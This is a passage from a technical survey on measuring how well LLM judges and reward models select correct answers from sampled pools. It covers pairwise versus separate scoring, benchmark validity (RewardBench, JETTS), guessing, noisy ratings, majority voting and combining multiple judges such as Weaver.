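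The GSM-Plus experiment by Sunkaraneni and colleagues is more informative, because it compares both methods on the same maths answers at several pool sizes. As the pools grew, pairwise judging kept recovering 77% to 80% of the possible gain. Separate scoring fell behind as ties for the highest possible score became more common, since another good answer can match that score but not exceed it.

Ties hurt selection only when some of the tied answers are wrong. Many were wrong here because the judge, Qwen3-1.7B, accepted 35% of wrong answers along with 96% of right ones. When the same model compared a right answer with a wrong one, it declared a tie in 18% of cases and chose the right answer in 97% of the rest.

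Direct comparison can't help much if the judge can't identify the better answer. When Qwen3.6-27B judged its own software fixes, it chose a winner in 68% of the pairs with one right and one wrong fix. Only 56% of those choices were correct, and recovery was 24%.

Zhou and colleagues found similar leniency in judges that scored answers from 1 to 5. The most lenient gave all ten candidates for a problem the same high score. Pairwise judging did better than scoring each answer separately on all eight of their datasets except the coding benchmark MBPP+.

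Two less expensive ways to break ties are averaging repeated scores and reading the model's probabilities. Landesberg averaged five scores per answer on 500 prompts, which cut the share of pools with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%. Accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so noise probably decided most of the broken ties. Taubenfeld and colleagues had more success with probabilities. For two of their confidence measures, they asked the model for a 0 or a 1. One measure records the stated digit, and the other records the probability of stating 1. Using the probability raised the share of right answers ranked above wrong ones from 52.2% to 62.3%.

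Comparing every pair becomes impractical in large pools, since 100 candidates make 4,950 pairs. A knockout tournament needs only 99 matches. Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested both methods on SWE-bench Verified, with eight candidate fixes per bug. The knockout solved 75.2% of bugs with 20 judge calls per bug, and comparing all pairs solved 76.2% with 78 calls. Choosing a fix at random solved 68.4%.

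### Small judges that look as good as large ones

Checks that only compare answers to the same prompt avoid the between-problem part. RewardBench, a widely used benchmark for reward models and judges, is one such check. It shows the judge two responses to a prompt and tests whether the judge prefers the better one. Its scores can still be misleading about how well a judge selects.

Zhou and colleagues built the JETTS benchmark to test judges in the setting where people use them. They tested ten judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters on answers from eight generators with 6.7 to 72 billion. The eight datasets covered maths, code and instruction following. Each pool of ten answers contained one generator's greedy answer and nine of its random samples. They scored the judges by recovery, using the greedy answer as the baseline.

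Judges that did well on RewardBench generally did well on JETTS too, but small and large judges differed much more on JETTS. Skywork-Critic 8B was only about 4 points less accurate than the 70B version on RewardBench, so a user might reasonably have chosen the smaller model. On JETTS, the 8B judge recovered 3.9% of the possible gain and the 70B judge recovered 17.7%. SFR-Judge recovered 3.5% at 8B, 1.3% at 12B and 17.1% at 70B.

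One reason is that picking the best of ten answers is harder than ranking one pair. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle different preferences, notes that a single ranking error is enough to fail a best-of-N item. Suppose a judge ranks a right answer above any given wrong one 90% of the time, and its errors are independent. It then ranks the right answer above all nine wrong ones 39% of the time. At 94% per pair, this rises to 57%, so a 4-point difference in pairwise accuracy becomes a 19-point difference in selection. In practice, errors are correlated and most pools hold more than one right answer, so the effect is usually smaller.

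Zhou and colleagues suggest another reason. RewardBench pairs responses from different generators, so a judge can sometimes find the better one by its style, which is harder when all the answers come from one model. This is plausible, but a later test gives it little support. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a set of factual questions for *RewardBench 2* and tried both taking all four answers from one model and mixing models. Neither version was clearly harder, and reward models' scores on the different versions correlated above 0.85.

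A single benchmark score also doesn't show how a judge's usefulness varies between tasks. On JETTS, nearly all the judges helped most with instruction following and less with maths, and on code their selections were mostly worse than the greedy answer. In maths, selections by judges about a tenth the size of the generator were worse than the greedy answer on average.

### When benchmark scores do predict selection

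The best evidence that benchmarks can predict selection comes from Malik and colleagues. Most of the 1,865 prompts in RewardBench 2 have one right answer and three wrong ones, so the score is close to selected accuracy at k = 4. Malik and colleagues also had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers to questions from seven other benchmarks, including GSM8K, MATH and a coding test. RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average result of these choices. *RM-Bench* (2024), an earlier benchmark, also found that, on answers from one generator, higher-scoring reward models gave larger best-of-N gains in maths and code.

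This doesn't contradict the results above, because RewardBench 2 only compares answers to the same prompt, so agreement about which prompts are easy can't raise the score. Reward models also produce finely graded scores that rarely tie, but prompted judges often give tied scores when they rate each answer from 1 to 10. Malik and colleagues tried both this method and showing the judge all four answers at once, and reported whichever worked better. Someone who has a judge rate answers one at a time may therefore get worse results than the published score.

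The correlation also depends on including some very bad reward models. Across the 17 models for which Malik and colleagues give both scores, it is 0.92. The researchers deliberately made three of these models poor by training them on reversed preferences, and without those three the correlation is 0.66. One of the remaining models scored 66.7 on the benchmark and 50.0 when choosing among 16 answers, while another scored lower on the benchmark (60.0) but higher when choosing (53.6). The benchmark is therefore much less reliable for choosing between two decent reward models than for ruling out a bad one.

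The generator also matters. All the answers in the best-of-16 test came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak model. Malik and colleagues tried stronger generators first, but so many of the 16 answers were right that the reward model's choice was little evidence of its quality. Their result therefore applies to pools with a good mix of right and wrong answers.

The apparent strength of the link can depend on the statistic. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared the ranking of reward models on its own benchmark with their ranking in best-of-N selection. The two rankings matched at 0.92 by NDCG, which gives most weight to the top of a list, but only 0.26 by Spearman's rank correlation. Two other benchmarks had NDCG values of 0.66 and 0.70 with a Spearman correlation of 0.09, so a respectable NDCG is possible with almost no agreement about the order. The Spearman values are all multiples of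 1/35, which suggests that the comparison covered only six models, few enough that 0.26 could easily be due to chance.

A strong correlation between judges' benchmark scores and their selection performance can help predict which judges will select better, but not how much any of them will recover. With four candidates per prompt, Landesberg found 86.7% recovery on RewardBench 2 prompts but 31.8% on MATH problems. Determining how much a judge will recover requires measuring it on answers from the generator and task in question.

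## Ruling out causes other than a weak judge

Low recovery, even when measured on the right pool, doesn't prove that the judge is weak. Coverage may include correct answers that no judge could sensibly pick, the grading may mark correct choices as wrong, or something other than the judge may cause the flat curve. These causes show up differently in the data, and more than one can affect the same test.

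| Sign in the data | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage keeps rising on problems with few possible answers, and the correct solutions make no sense | Lucky guesses | Read some correct solutions, and mark each pool against another problem's key |
| Several judges agree on an answer that the key calls wrong | Wrong or narrow answer key | Have a person solve those problems without seeing the key |
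| The labels are quality ratings, and repeated ratings of one answer differ | Noise in the ratings | Pick the best answer with one set of ratings and score it with another |
| Many judges fail on the same problems, but a selector with test results or documents does well | Missing information | Give the judge that information |
| Selected accuracy falls after a change of generator, but only with a fixed threshold | Outdated threshold | Reset the threshold on the new generator's answers |
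| The curve levels off at the share of problems whose most common answer is right | Majority vote | Plot the vote and the judge's own choice separately |

### Lucky guesses

A candidate with the right final answer counts towards coverage even if its reasoning is nonsense. A judge that reads the reasoning may be right to reject that candidate, but the rejection can still widen the gap as if the judge had made a mistake.

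Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025), in *Keep Guessing?*, measured how many problems can be solved by guessing common answers without reading the problem. They ranked the answers in MATH's training set by frequency and used the top k as the k attempts at every test problem. With 1,000 guesses, the list covered 73% of the 128 problems that Brown and colleagues had used. Pythia-160M covered only 57% with 10,000 samples, and every Pythia model did worse than the list at the same number of attempts. On factual questions about people, places and other entities, this kind of list also beat the stronger Gemma 2 and Gemini models with enough attempts.

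To allow for guessing, Yona and colleagues rescale coverage so that the list scores zero:

$$\text{normalized coverage}(k)=\frac{\text{coverage}(k)-\text{guessing}(k)}{1-\text{guessing}(k)}.$$

Llama-3-70B-Instruct covered 97% of the MATH problems with 1,000 samples, or 89% after rescaling. Ten samples from the model followed by 990 guesses from the list covered 91%. Yona and colleagues suspect that models either know an answer or can do little better than informed guessing.

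The list is a demanding comparison because it never repeats an answer, while a model often does. The comparison also can't show how the model solved a problem, since the model may have worked out a correct answer that is also on the list.

Reading the solutions is a more direct check. Yona and colleagues read ten correct solutions to MATH problems by Pythia-12B and found wrong reasoning in nine. Brown and colleagues graded 105 correct GSM8K solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, three per problem, and got a very different result:

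| Share of the model's samples that are correct | Problems in this range | Solutions graded | Sound | Unsound | Key itself wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 5 | 15 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| 10–25% | 10 | 30 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| 25–75% | 29 | 30 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| 75–100% | 84 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

In total, 96 of the 105 solutions (91%) were sound, so a judge usually had sound reasoning to recognise. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) found that only one of 50 correct GSM8K answers was reached by wrong reasoning, and suggested that free-response answers are hard to reach by coincidence.

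The hand grading is good evidence for GSM8K but weak for harder problems. The hardest range has only four problems with a valid answer key. Even if their 12 solutions were independent, the true share of sound solutions could be from about 65% to 98%. The 57-point gap appeared on MATH, where correct samples are often much rarer, and Brown and colleagues hand-graded no MATH solutions.

An evaluator who suspects guessing can read one solution with a correct final answer for each of 30 problems the judge got wrong. If the reasoning in all 30 is sound, probably fewer than 10% of such solutions have unsound reasoning.

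#### A control with no information

A study of heart-rate measurement suggests an easier check. In *Oracle headroom without signal*, Rahman, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) estimated heart rate from thermal video in 168 ways. An oracle that always picked the estimate closest to the true rate was off by 0.91 beats per minute on average. No method that chose without knowing the true rate did better than giving the same average rate every time, which was off by 8.61 beats per minute.

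Rahman and colleagues then ran the oracle on 24 estimates from the wrong recording, usually of the same person at another time. Its error was 4.62 beats per minute, compared with 4.61 on estimates from the right recording. The oracle had done well because one of many plausible numbers is usually close to the truth.

An evaluator can estimate how much coverage is due to chance by marking each problem's candidate answers against the key of another problem with the same type of answer. The estimate is the share of problems with a match. It probably understates guessing, since a model that guesses still chooses answers that suit the question.

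### Requiring several correct samples

Another way to exclude luck is to count a problem only if the generator solves it repeatedly. *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (2024) introduced G-Pass@k, the chance that at least a set share of k samples is correct. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, Cover@τ, the share of problems that the generator solves in at least a fraction τ of attempts.

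Dragoi and colleagues show that ordinary coverage is a weighted average of this measure over all thresholds:

$$\text{coverage}(k)=\int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,\text{Cover@}\tau\;d\tau.$$

The average threshold under these weights is 1/(k+1), which is 50% for one sample and about 1% for 100. Coverage at large k therefore mostly counts problems that the generator solves, however rarely.

One test set has probability questions with only 30 different answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct covered every question within 8,192 samples, but guessing randomly among the 30 answers would cover 97% of the questions after 100 attempts.

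Repeated success is much harder to get by luck than a single success. With 64 random picks from 30 answers, the chance of at least one correct pick is 89%, but the chance of at least eight is about 0.1%. Across five OMEGA maths tasks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a success rate of at least 20% on 14.9% of problems, but a rate of at least 80% on only 1.1%.

The threshold also has to be high enough for the number of samples. With 16 samples, a threshold of 5% requires only one correct answer, so it is no stricter than ordinary coverage.

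These measures describe the generator and can't replace coverage as the upper curve in a test of a judge, because a judge may pick the one correct answer in a hundred, and its accuracy could then exceed the stricter measure. A better test uses a pilot sample to find the problems that the generator solves more often than chance, then draws both curves for those problems alone. If the gap remains, guessing doesn't explain it. However, this filter also drops problems with rare but sound solutions, where a good judge would be most useful.

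### The dispute over coverage at very large k

Researchers disagree about whether coverage at very large k measures what a model can do. The dispute began with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains models on problems whose answers a program can check. A model usually does better with one attempt after RLVR, but the same model without RLVR often does better when both get a very large number of attempts.

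*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) treats the problems a model solves within 256 samples as the ones it can reach, so training that lowers this coverage reduces what the model can reach. On this view, a correct answer that appears once in 256 samples shows real ability, and a good selector could pick it out. Dragoi and colleagues object that, as samples increase, coverage approaches 100% for any model with some chance of success on every problem, so it mixes ability with luck.

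*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a compromise called CoT-Pass@K, which counts a sample only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. A language model judges the reasoning, so the measure depends on the kind of judgment that a comparison of coverage and judge-selected accuracy is meant to evaluate.

Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested that judgment on 720 correct solutions. They changed one number in the middle of each solution and left the final answer alone. Three judges had accepted 93%, 98% and 90% of the original solutions, and they accepted 93%, 98% and 92% of the altered ones. The judges were also nearly as willing to accept solutions with a larger flaw, in which the last quarter of the reasoning was missing.

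Adding the reasoning check lowered coverage by 19.7 points on average for an older generation of models and by 4.1 points for a newer one. The newer models may guess less, but the smaller drop doesn't establish this because the judges miss some reasoning errors.

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, looked for guesses without using a judge. They cut a solution off at various points, had the model finish it 128 times from each point, and recorded how often it reached the right answer. If the success rate stays near zero until the end and then jumps, the earlier reasoning probably contributed little. On AIME 2024 competition problems, this late jump occurred in 20% of correct solutions by Qwen2.5-1.5B, 5% by Llama-3.1-70B and none by Qwen3-32B. A late jump could also mean that the last step was the hard one, although most of the solutions that Bachmann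 and colleagues read were guesses.

The amount of coverage a judge could use therefore depends on the generator and the task. All coverage is usable when Lean checks the proofs, because a proof it accepts is valid even if the model found it by luck. When a weak model gives thousands of short numerical answers, much of its coverage may be luck. The smaller Llama model's results on MATH fall somewhere between these two cases. Its gap was already 42 points at 100 samples, and the 15 points of coverage it gained after that came from problems it rarely solves, where correct answers are most likely to be guesses.

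### Wrong or narrow answer keys

An error in the answer key affects the gap only if some candidate matches the wrong entry. If none does, the problem counts as unsolved and lowers both curves equally. If one does, the problem counts towards coverage, but the judge is marked correct only if it picks the same wrong answer.

The GSM8K problem with a wrong key illustrates both cases. The smaller Llama model occasionally gave the wrong answer listed in the key, so three of its solutions appear in the last column of the grading table. The larger model never gave that answer in 10,000 attempts, and this was the only problem it failed to "solve". When a strong generator never matches the key on a problem in an otherwise easy set, it is worth checking the key.

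A few such errors matter when the gap is small. If 4 of 128 keys are wrong and a candidate matches each wrong key, even a perfect judge has a gap of 3 points, as large as the one Bay and Yearick found for majority vote on GSM8K with the larger Llama model.

An answer key can also be too narrow. It may list 0.5 and reject 1/2, or a test suite may accept only one output when the problem allows several, as happens in CodeContests. A judge that picks a correct answer that is marked wrong then appears to have made a mistake.

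To find these problems, the evaluator can look for answers that several judges choose but that don't match the key, then ask a person to solve those problems without seeing the key. The person should also recheck some of the judge's apparent successes, because rechecking only the failures can only raise the judge's score.

### Noisy quality ratings

Some tests rate answers for quality instead of marking them right or wrong. The oracle selector then picks the answer with the highest rating. That rating is usually higher than the answer's true quality, just as a noisy judge's winning score is. No judge can close the part of the gap that comes from this excess.

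Suppose the true quality of answers to a prompt has a standard deviation of 0.1, the ratings add independent errors of the same size, and both follow normal distributions. With four answers, the highest true quality is 0.103 above average, but the highest rating is 0.146 above average. A judge that always picks the truly best answer therefore has a recovery of 0.103/0.146, or 71%. Under these assumptions, adding more candidates doesn't change that figure.

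Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, prove how large the error in the winner's rating can be without assuming a normal distribution. For M unbiased ratings with independent errors of standard deviation σ, the highest one overstates the winner's quality by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{M-1}{2}}$$

on average. This is 1.22σ for four answers and 2.74σ for sixteen.

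Shah and Li deal with noisy judge scores by choosing answers with one set of scores and evaluating them with another. The same method can also check the ratings. In the example above, it gives a gain of 0.073, which is too low because choosing with the first set sometimes gives the wrong answer. The true gain of 0.103 lies between this and the inflated 0.146.

Landesberg's test on chatbot prompts uses reference scores of this type, which Landesberg calls proxies for true quality. Noise may explain some of GPT-5's low recovery of 21%, but probably not most of it. GPT-5.2 recovered 69.4% on a sample of 500 prompts, so a judge can recover that much despite the noise, unless GPT-5.2 shares the errors in the reference scores.

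#### Measured cases

The clearest measurements come from choosing among models instead of answers. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, trained five versions of one vision-language model that differed only in their random seed. Each version answered 240 geometry problems 16 times. A problem counted as covered if a version's success rate on it was at least 10%.

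Choosing the best version for each problem seemed to raise coverage by 11.3 points over the best single version. Cakiroglu and colleagues shuffled the recorded successes among the versions at random, which removes any real difference between them. The shuffled data still gave an average gain of 9.6 points. When they chose versions using half of the answers and scored them on the other half, only 2.0 points remained.

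Every answer had an exact mark here, but a success rate estimated from 16 answers is still noisy. With 64 answers per version, which reduces the noise, the apparent gain fell to 5.8 points. The shuffling test can also miss real differences. In simulations with a true gain of about 5 points, it detected the gain half the time with 16 answers and 90% of the time with 64.

The size of the effect varies. In *VidRouteBench* (2026), which compares settings for generating videos, 47% of the apparent gain remained when the researchers chose settings with one random seed and scored them with another. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) found much less noise among nine language models. An oracle that chose a model for each question scored 82.7% when correctness was based on one answer per model, and got a similar score when it was based on the majority of ten answers.

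This problem doesn't arise when a judge chooses from a fixed pool with a sound answer key, because the oracle's chosen answer is actually correct. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) proves that when answers are marked without error, the measured advantage of an oracle over the best single model is, if anything, too small on average. This is because the evaluator picks the best single model using the same data, which inflates that model's measured accuracy.

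### A judge without the information it needs

The oracle selector knows which candidates are correct. A judge knows only what is in front of it, written Z here, and even the best possible judge can do no better than pick the candidate most likely to be correct given Z:

$$\text{selected accuracy}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{j}\Pr(y_j=1\mid Z)\Big]\;\le\;\text{coverage}.$$

Suppose two candidate answers give different dates for a meeting, one of which is right, and the judge can't see the only document that contains the date. Coverage is 100%, but if the two dates look equally plausible, no judge can score above 50%. The missing document accounts for the entire 50-point gap.

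Shihab and colleagues derived this bound for routers, which choose a model to answer a question before seeing any answers. On four benchmarks with eight models, an oracle beat the best single model by 9.7 to 30.7 points, but the best router recovered only 7.5% to 14.4% of that difference. They also warn that when a router gains nothing, the question may still contain useful information that a better router could use, and the same is true of a judge.

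Hu used the same LiveCodeBench pools to compare selectors that had different information. The language model described earlier, which only read the programs, had a recovery of 30%. A selector that ran the problem's public tests had a recovery of 69%. It chose a correct program in 235 of the 339 cases in which the first program was wrong and another was right, and it never replaced a correct first program with a wrong one.

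Some of the language model's shortfall may therefore come from not having the test results. But the selectors also differ in other ways, and a good enough reader could have worked out from the code whether the tests would pass. Distinguishing a weak judge from a poorly informed one requires giving the same judge the extra information, as in the experiments in the next section.

### A changed generator

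A judge can seem to get worse when a team replaces the generator, even if the judge separates right from wrong answers as well as before. This can happen when the judge accepts answers above a fixed score and scores all of the new generator's answers higher.

Suppose a judge's scores average 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 0, the judge accepts 84% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones. If a new generator's answers all score half a point higher, the same threshold accepts 93% of right answers and 31% of wrong ones. On a problem where half of the answers are right, the precision ceiling falls from 84% to 75%. Raising the threshold to 0.5 returns the ceiling to 84%.

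Iyengar's comparison of two Llama models, described earlier, is evidence of such a shift in real reward models. For most of the 19 reward models, the stronger Llama model's wrong answers passed a fixed threshold more often than the weaker model's, which would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.004). Resetting the threshold for each generator removed the difference.

The comparison covers one pair of related models on one benchmark, so it doesn't show that resetting the threshold always works. Resetting also requires some marked answers from the new generator, and it isn't possible with a test that only passes or fails a program.

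To check whether a fixed threshold is causing the drop in accuracy, the evaluator can choose the highest-scoring answer instead, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking. If accuracy falls with the threshold but not with this method, the threshold is the likely cause. If it falls with both, the new generator may produce wrong answers that are harder to recognise, or may solve fewer of the problems, so the evaluator should compare recovery as well as accuracy.

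### A majority-vote plateau

A flat accuracy curve in a paper may come from majority voting rather than a judge. On the MATH samples from the smaller Llama model, majority-vote accuracy stays near 43% while coverage reaches 98%. That plateau reflects how often the generator's most common answer is right, so it isn't evidence about any judge.

When votes are weighted by a reward model's scores, the right answer can lose even if the model ranks it first, so the loss may be wrongly blamed on a weak judge. Suppose the right answer appears once among 100 candidates and one wrong answer appears 40 times. The right answer wins only if its score is more than 40 times the average score of those 40 wrong candidates.

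In the MATH experiment by Brown and colleagues, accuracy also levelled off when they selected the answer the reward model scored highest, so voting alone doesn't explain their result. An evaluator can run the same comparison on any pool of samples by using the judge's scores once to pick the top answer and once to weight votes.

The vote can also plateau at a lower accuracy when a program treats equivalent answers, such as 1/2 and 0.5, as different and splits their votes. On hard MATH problems, Hu found that a selector based on symbolic equivalence was 4.67 points more accurate than an ordinary majority vote. A judge that beats a vote with this flaw may therefore lose its advantage once equivalent answers are counted together.

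## Confirming the diagnosis by changing only the judge

If none of these other causes explains the gap, a weak judge is the most likely explanation. The evaluator can test this by changing one thing about the judge and having it choose again from the same candidates, using the same answer key.

Changing only the judge doesn't change coverage, which depends only on the sample pool and the answer key. Any rise in selected accuracy therefore narrows the gap by the same amount, so an evaluator can compare two judges without measuring coverage.

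If the gap narrows, the original judge was missing correct answers that a better or better-equipped judge could select from the same pool. An unchanged gap is harder to interpret, because the change may not have addressed the judge's weakness, the new judge may have the same weakness, or the remaining correct answers may be impossible to recognise. One failed change is therefore weak evidence that the judge is not causing the gap.

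A prompted judge's scores vary between calls, so it helps to run the original judge twice to see how much its accuracy varies by chance. An evaluator who tries many changes to the judge and keeps the best one should measure the improvement again on new problems, because some of it is probably due to chance.

### More information

A judge that sees only a proposed software fix may not know how the rest of the program works. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* tested whether this matters. Qwen3.6-27B compared pairs of its own fixes for SWE-bench Verified bugs, first with only the patches and then also with access to the repository. Both tests used the same pool of eight fixes per bug, with coverage of 79.2%.

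| | Patches only | With repository |
|---|---|---|
| Selected accuracy | 67.0% | 69.6% |
| Gap | 12.2 points | 9.6 points |
| Ties between a right and a wrong fix | 32% | 33% |
| Accuracy when the judge chose a winner | 56% | 63% |
| Reported recovery | 24% | 40% |

Repository access made the judge's choices more accurate but did not reduce ties. Some of the original gap was therefore due to missing information. The improvement was 13 of the 500 bugs, which would be statistically significant only if the outcomes with and without access differed on fewer than about 44 bugs.

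The recovery figures are less reliable than the gap. They imply a baseline of about 63.2%, but elsewhere the paper gives 66.4% as the accuracy of a random choice from this generator's pool. With a 66.4% baseline, recovery rises from 5% to 25%. The gap narrows by 2.6 points whichever baseline is right.

Most of the gap remained, but this doesn't show that the correct fixes the judge still missed were unrecognisable. Another pairwise selector in the same paper reached 72.3% on a pool that came from this generator and had the same coverage. A judge may also have the information it needs without being able to use it.

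Sometimes the missing information is text that the prompt cut off. The standard judging prompts in these experiments included only the first 2,000 characters of the bug report and the first 8,000 of each patch. Raising such limits is an easy first change to try.

### More calls

Asking a judge the same question several times and taking the majority verdict removes random errors, but it can make systematic errors worse. Iyengar explains this by giving each candidate its own probability of acceptance on a single call. With enough calls, the majority accepts nearly every candidate whose probability is above one half and rejects nearly every candidate whose probability is below it.

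Suppose two judges each accept 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones on a single call, and half of the candidates are right. Both have a precision ceiling of 75%. Every right answer has a 90% chance of acceptance, so a large majority vote accepts them all. The judges differ only on wrong answers:

- The first judge has a 30% chance of accepting each wrong answer. A large majority vote rejects all of them, and the ceiling rises to 100%.
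- The second judge has a 60% chance of accepting four in ten of the wrong answers and a 10% chance of accepting the others. A large majority vote accepts those four in ten every time, and the ceiling falls to 71%.

In general, let T<sub>k</sub> and F<sub>k</sub> be the shares of right and wrong answers that a majority of k calls accepts. The odds that an accepted answer is right are proportional to T<sub>k</sub>/F<sub>k</sub>, so k calls lower the ceiling compared with one call exactly when

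$$\frac{F_k}{F_1}>\frac{T_k}{T_1}.$$

Accepting more wrong answers lowers the ceiling only if wrong acceptances grow by a larger factor than right ones. For the second judge, wrong acceptances grow by a factor of 1.33, compared with 1.11 for right ones.

Iyengar tested this on published pools of 100 answers per question, each with stored verdicts from eight language-model judges.

| Nine calls compared with one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
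|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of right answers | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Acceptance of wrong answers | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Change in selected accuracy, 4 candidates | between −0.3 and +0.1 points | +1.2 points |
| Change, 16 candidates | between −0.3 and +0.1 points | +3.3 points |
| Change, 64 candidates | between −0.3 and +0.1 points | +4.8 points |

On GPQA, some of the gap came from judge errors that other verdicts could outvote. Using nine judge calls raised the ceiling on selected accuracy for 86% of questions. The benefit grew with the sample pool because larger pools bring selected accuracy closer to that ceiling.

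On MATH-500, nine calls lowered the ceiling on 61% of problems, although the average hardly changed. For a third of the 11,015 wrong answers, at least six of the eight judges accepted the answer, and more votes can't correct an error that most voters make. Choosing by a better combination of judges, described below, raised accuracy on this pool well above what these verdicts achieved, so the right answers could still be recognised.

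Each of the nine calls went to one of the eight judges at random, so the nine calls used between five and six different judges on average. The GPQA result is therefore stronger evidence for asking different judges than for asking the same judge repeatedly. Repeated calls don't help when a judge always gives the same verdict on the same answer.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues repeatedly called one judge, GPT-5.4 nano. It compared every pair in a fixed pool of eight SWE-bench fixes per bug, and the pool's coverage was 79.0%.

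| Votes per pair | Judge calls per bug | Selected accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 75.5% | 3.5 points |
| 3 | 78 | 76.2% | 2.8 points |
| 5 | 131 | 76.2% | 2.8 points |
| 15 | 368 | 75.9% | 3.1 points |

Random error accounts for little of this gap. Going from one vote to three fixed only about three more bugs, and further votes did not help. The judge makes most of its remaining mistakes consistently, so reducing them would take a different judge, prompt or source of information.

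We can't reliably predict the benefit of extra calls from a judge's average error rates. Iyengar tried this for GPQA with 64 candidates and predicted a gain of 10.0 points, but the actual gain was 4.8. The judges' error rates varied with question difficulty, and the averages didn't reflect this.

A test of extra judge calls also has to keep the pool of answers fixed, rather than the budget. Iyengar ran a second test in which each judge call used as much of the budget as generating a new answer. On GPQA, always using nine calls scored 3.8 points below the best division of the budget, while always using one call scored 2.6 points below. The extra calls left less budget for generating answers, so the pools were smaller. This result is relevant to dividing a budget, but it doesn't show that nine calls judge less accurately than one.

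### More judges

Several poor judges can make a good one if they make different mistakes and the more accurate ones count for more. The accuracies are hard to learn without an answer key, but a judge's agreement with other judges contains information about them. Saad-Falcon and colleagues use this in Weaver, the method behind the weighted combination of judges that did well on MATH-500. It works as follows:

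1. Up to 33 reward models and prompted judges score every candidate.
2. Weaver converts each score to accept or reject and discards judges that seem too unreliable.
3. It estimates the overall share of correct answers, π, from labels for 1% of the test questions.
4. It estimates each judge's true and false acceptance rates from how often pairs of judges agree.
5. It combines the verdicts into a probability that each candidate is correct and picks the highest.

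The fourth step assumes that judges make independent errors once the correctness of the answer is given. If judge i has true acceptance rate t<sub>i</sub> and false acceptance rate f<sub>i</sub>, then

$$\Pr(i\text{ and }j\text{ both accept})=\pi\,t_it_j+(1-\pi)f_if_j.$$

The left side can be counted without knowing which answers are correct. Weaver finds the rates that best fit both these counts for all pairs and each judge's overall acceptance rate.

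A small example shows why agreement is informative. Suppose half of the answers are right, and judges A, B and C are each equally accurate on right and wrong answers. A and B agree 74% of the time, A and C 58%, and B and C 56%. If a judge's accuracy is a, let x = 2a − 1. Two judges then agree with probability (1 + x<sub>i</sub>x<sub>j</sub>)/2, so the three products are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. This gives

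$$x_A^2=\frac{0.48\times0.16}{0.12}=0.64.$$

If all three judges are better than chance, A is right 90% of the time, B 80% and C 60%. A majority vote would reject an answer that only A accepts, even though the odds that it is right are 9 × (1/4) × (1/1.5) = 1.5, or a probability of 60%.

#### What Weaver achieved

Saad-Falcon and colleagues compared selectors on the same questions, with 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. One of the selectors was self-verification, in which one model checks each answer many times. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) studied this method in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*.

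| | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0% | 42.9% | 82.6% | 69.9% |
| Self-verification | 78.1% | 43.1% | 82.0% | 69.5% |
| Best reward model on a public leaderboard | 78.2% | 49.7% | 86.0% | 77.0% |
| Majority vote | 83.0% | 47.4% | 84.1% | 74.4% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 94.9% | 90.2% |
| Coverage | 98.6% | 81.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% |

Averaged over the four sets, majority vote scored 72.2% and Weaver scored 87.7%, while coverage was 91.9%. Weaver recovered 78% of the possible gain over majority vote. On MMLU Pro, the gap to coverage was 15 points for the leaderboard's best reward model and less than 2 for Weaver. Nearly all of the reward model's gap there came from correct answers that other judges could recognise.

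Self-verification was no better than taking the first answer. This suggests that repeated checks add little when the checking model can't recognise the errors. It doesn't show that self-verification never works, since Zhao and colleagues had much better results when Gemini 1.5 Pro checked its own answers.

Weaver changes both the number of judges and how it combines their scores. To isolate the effect of the weighting, Saad-Falcon and colleagues also compared Weaver with a plain average of the same judges' scores. Weaver was 2.4 to 10.1 points more accurate, so the weighting matters. The number of judges matters too, since adding judges to the best single one raised accuracy by up to 8.5 points, with smaller gains as more were added.

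#### Doubts about the method

The independence assumption is probably wrong for these judges. The eight judges in Iyengar's MATH-500 test accepted 50.7% of wrong answers on average. If their errors were independent, only about 15% of wrong answers would be accepted by at least six judges, but a third were. Judges that share mistakes agree often, so Weaver can overestimate their accuracy. It may still choose well, as the results show, but its accuracy estimates can't safely replace marking answers with a key.

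The two papers also conflict on GPQA. Weaver scored 72.1% on GPQA Diamond, but only about 43% in Iyengar's test, which used a larger set of 646 questions. The different questions may explain some of the gap, but a difference of almost 30 points is still a good reason to retest the method before relying on the GPQA result.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also tried fitting separate weights for easier and harder questions, which they grouped by the observed share of correct answers. A user without an answer key could not form these groups, so any accuracy gained this way would overstate how well the method works in practice.

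Weaver needs few labels, and *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) combines judges with none. In the example above, the three agreement rates were enough to find the judges' accuracies once the share of right answers was known. If the three judges are independent, that share can also be found without labels, because the full pattern of their verdicts has seven free frequencies, enough to solve for the share and all six acceptance rates. An evaluator still needs an answer key to check whether the combination narrows the gap.

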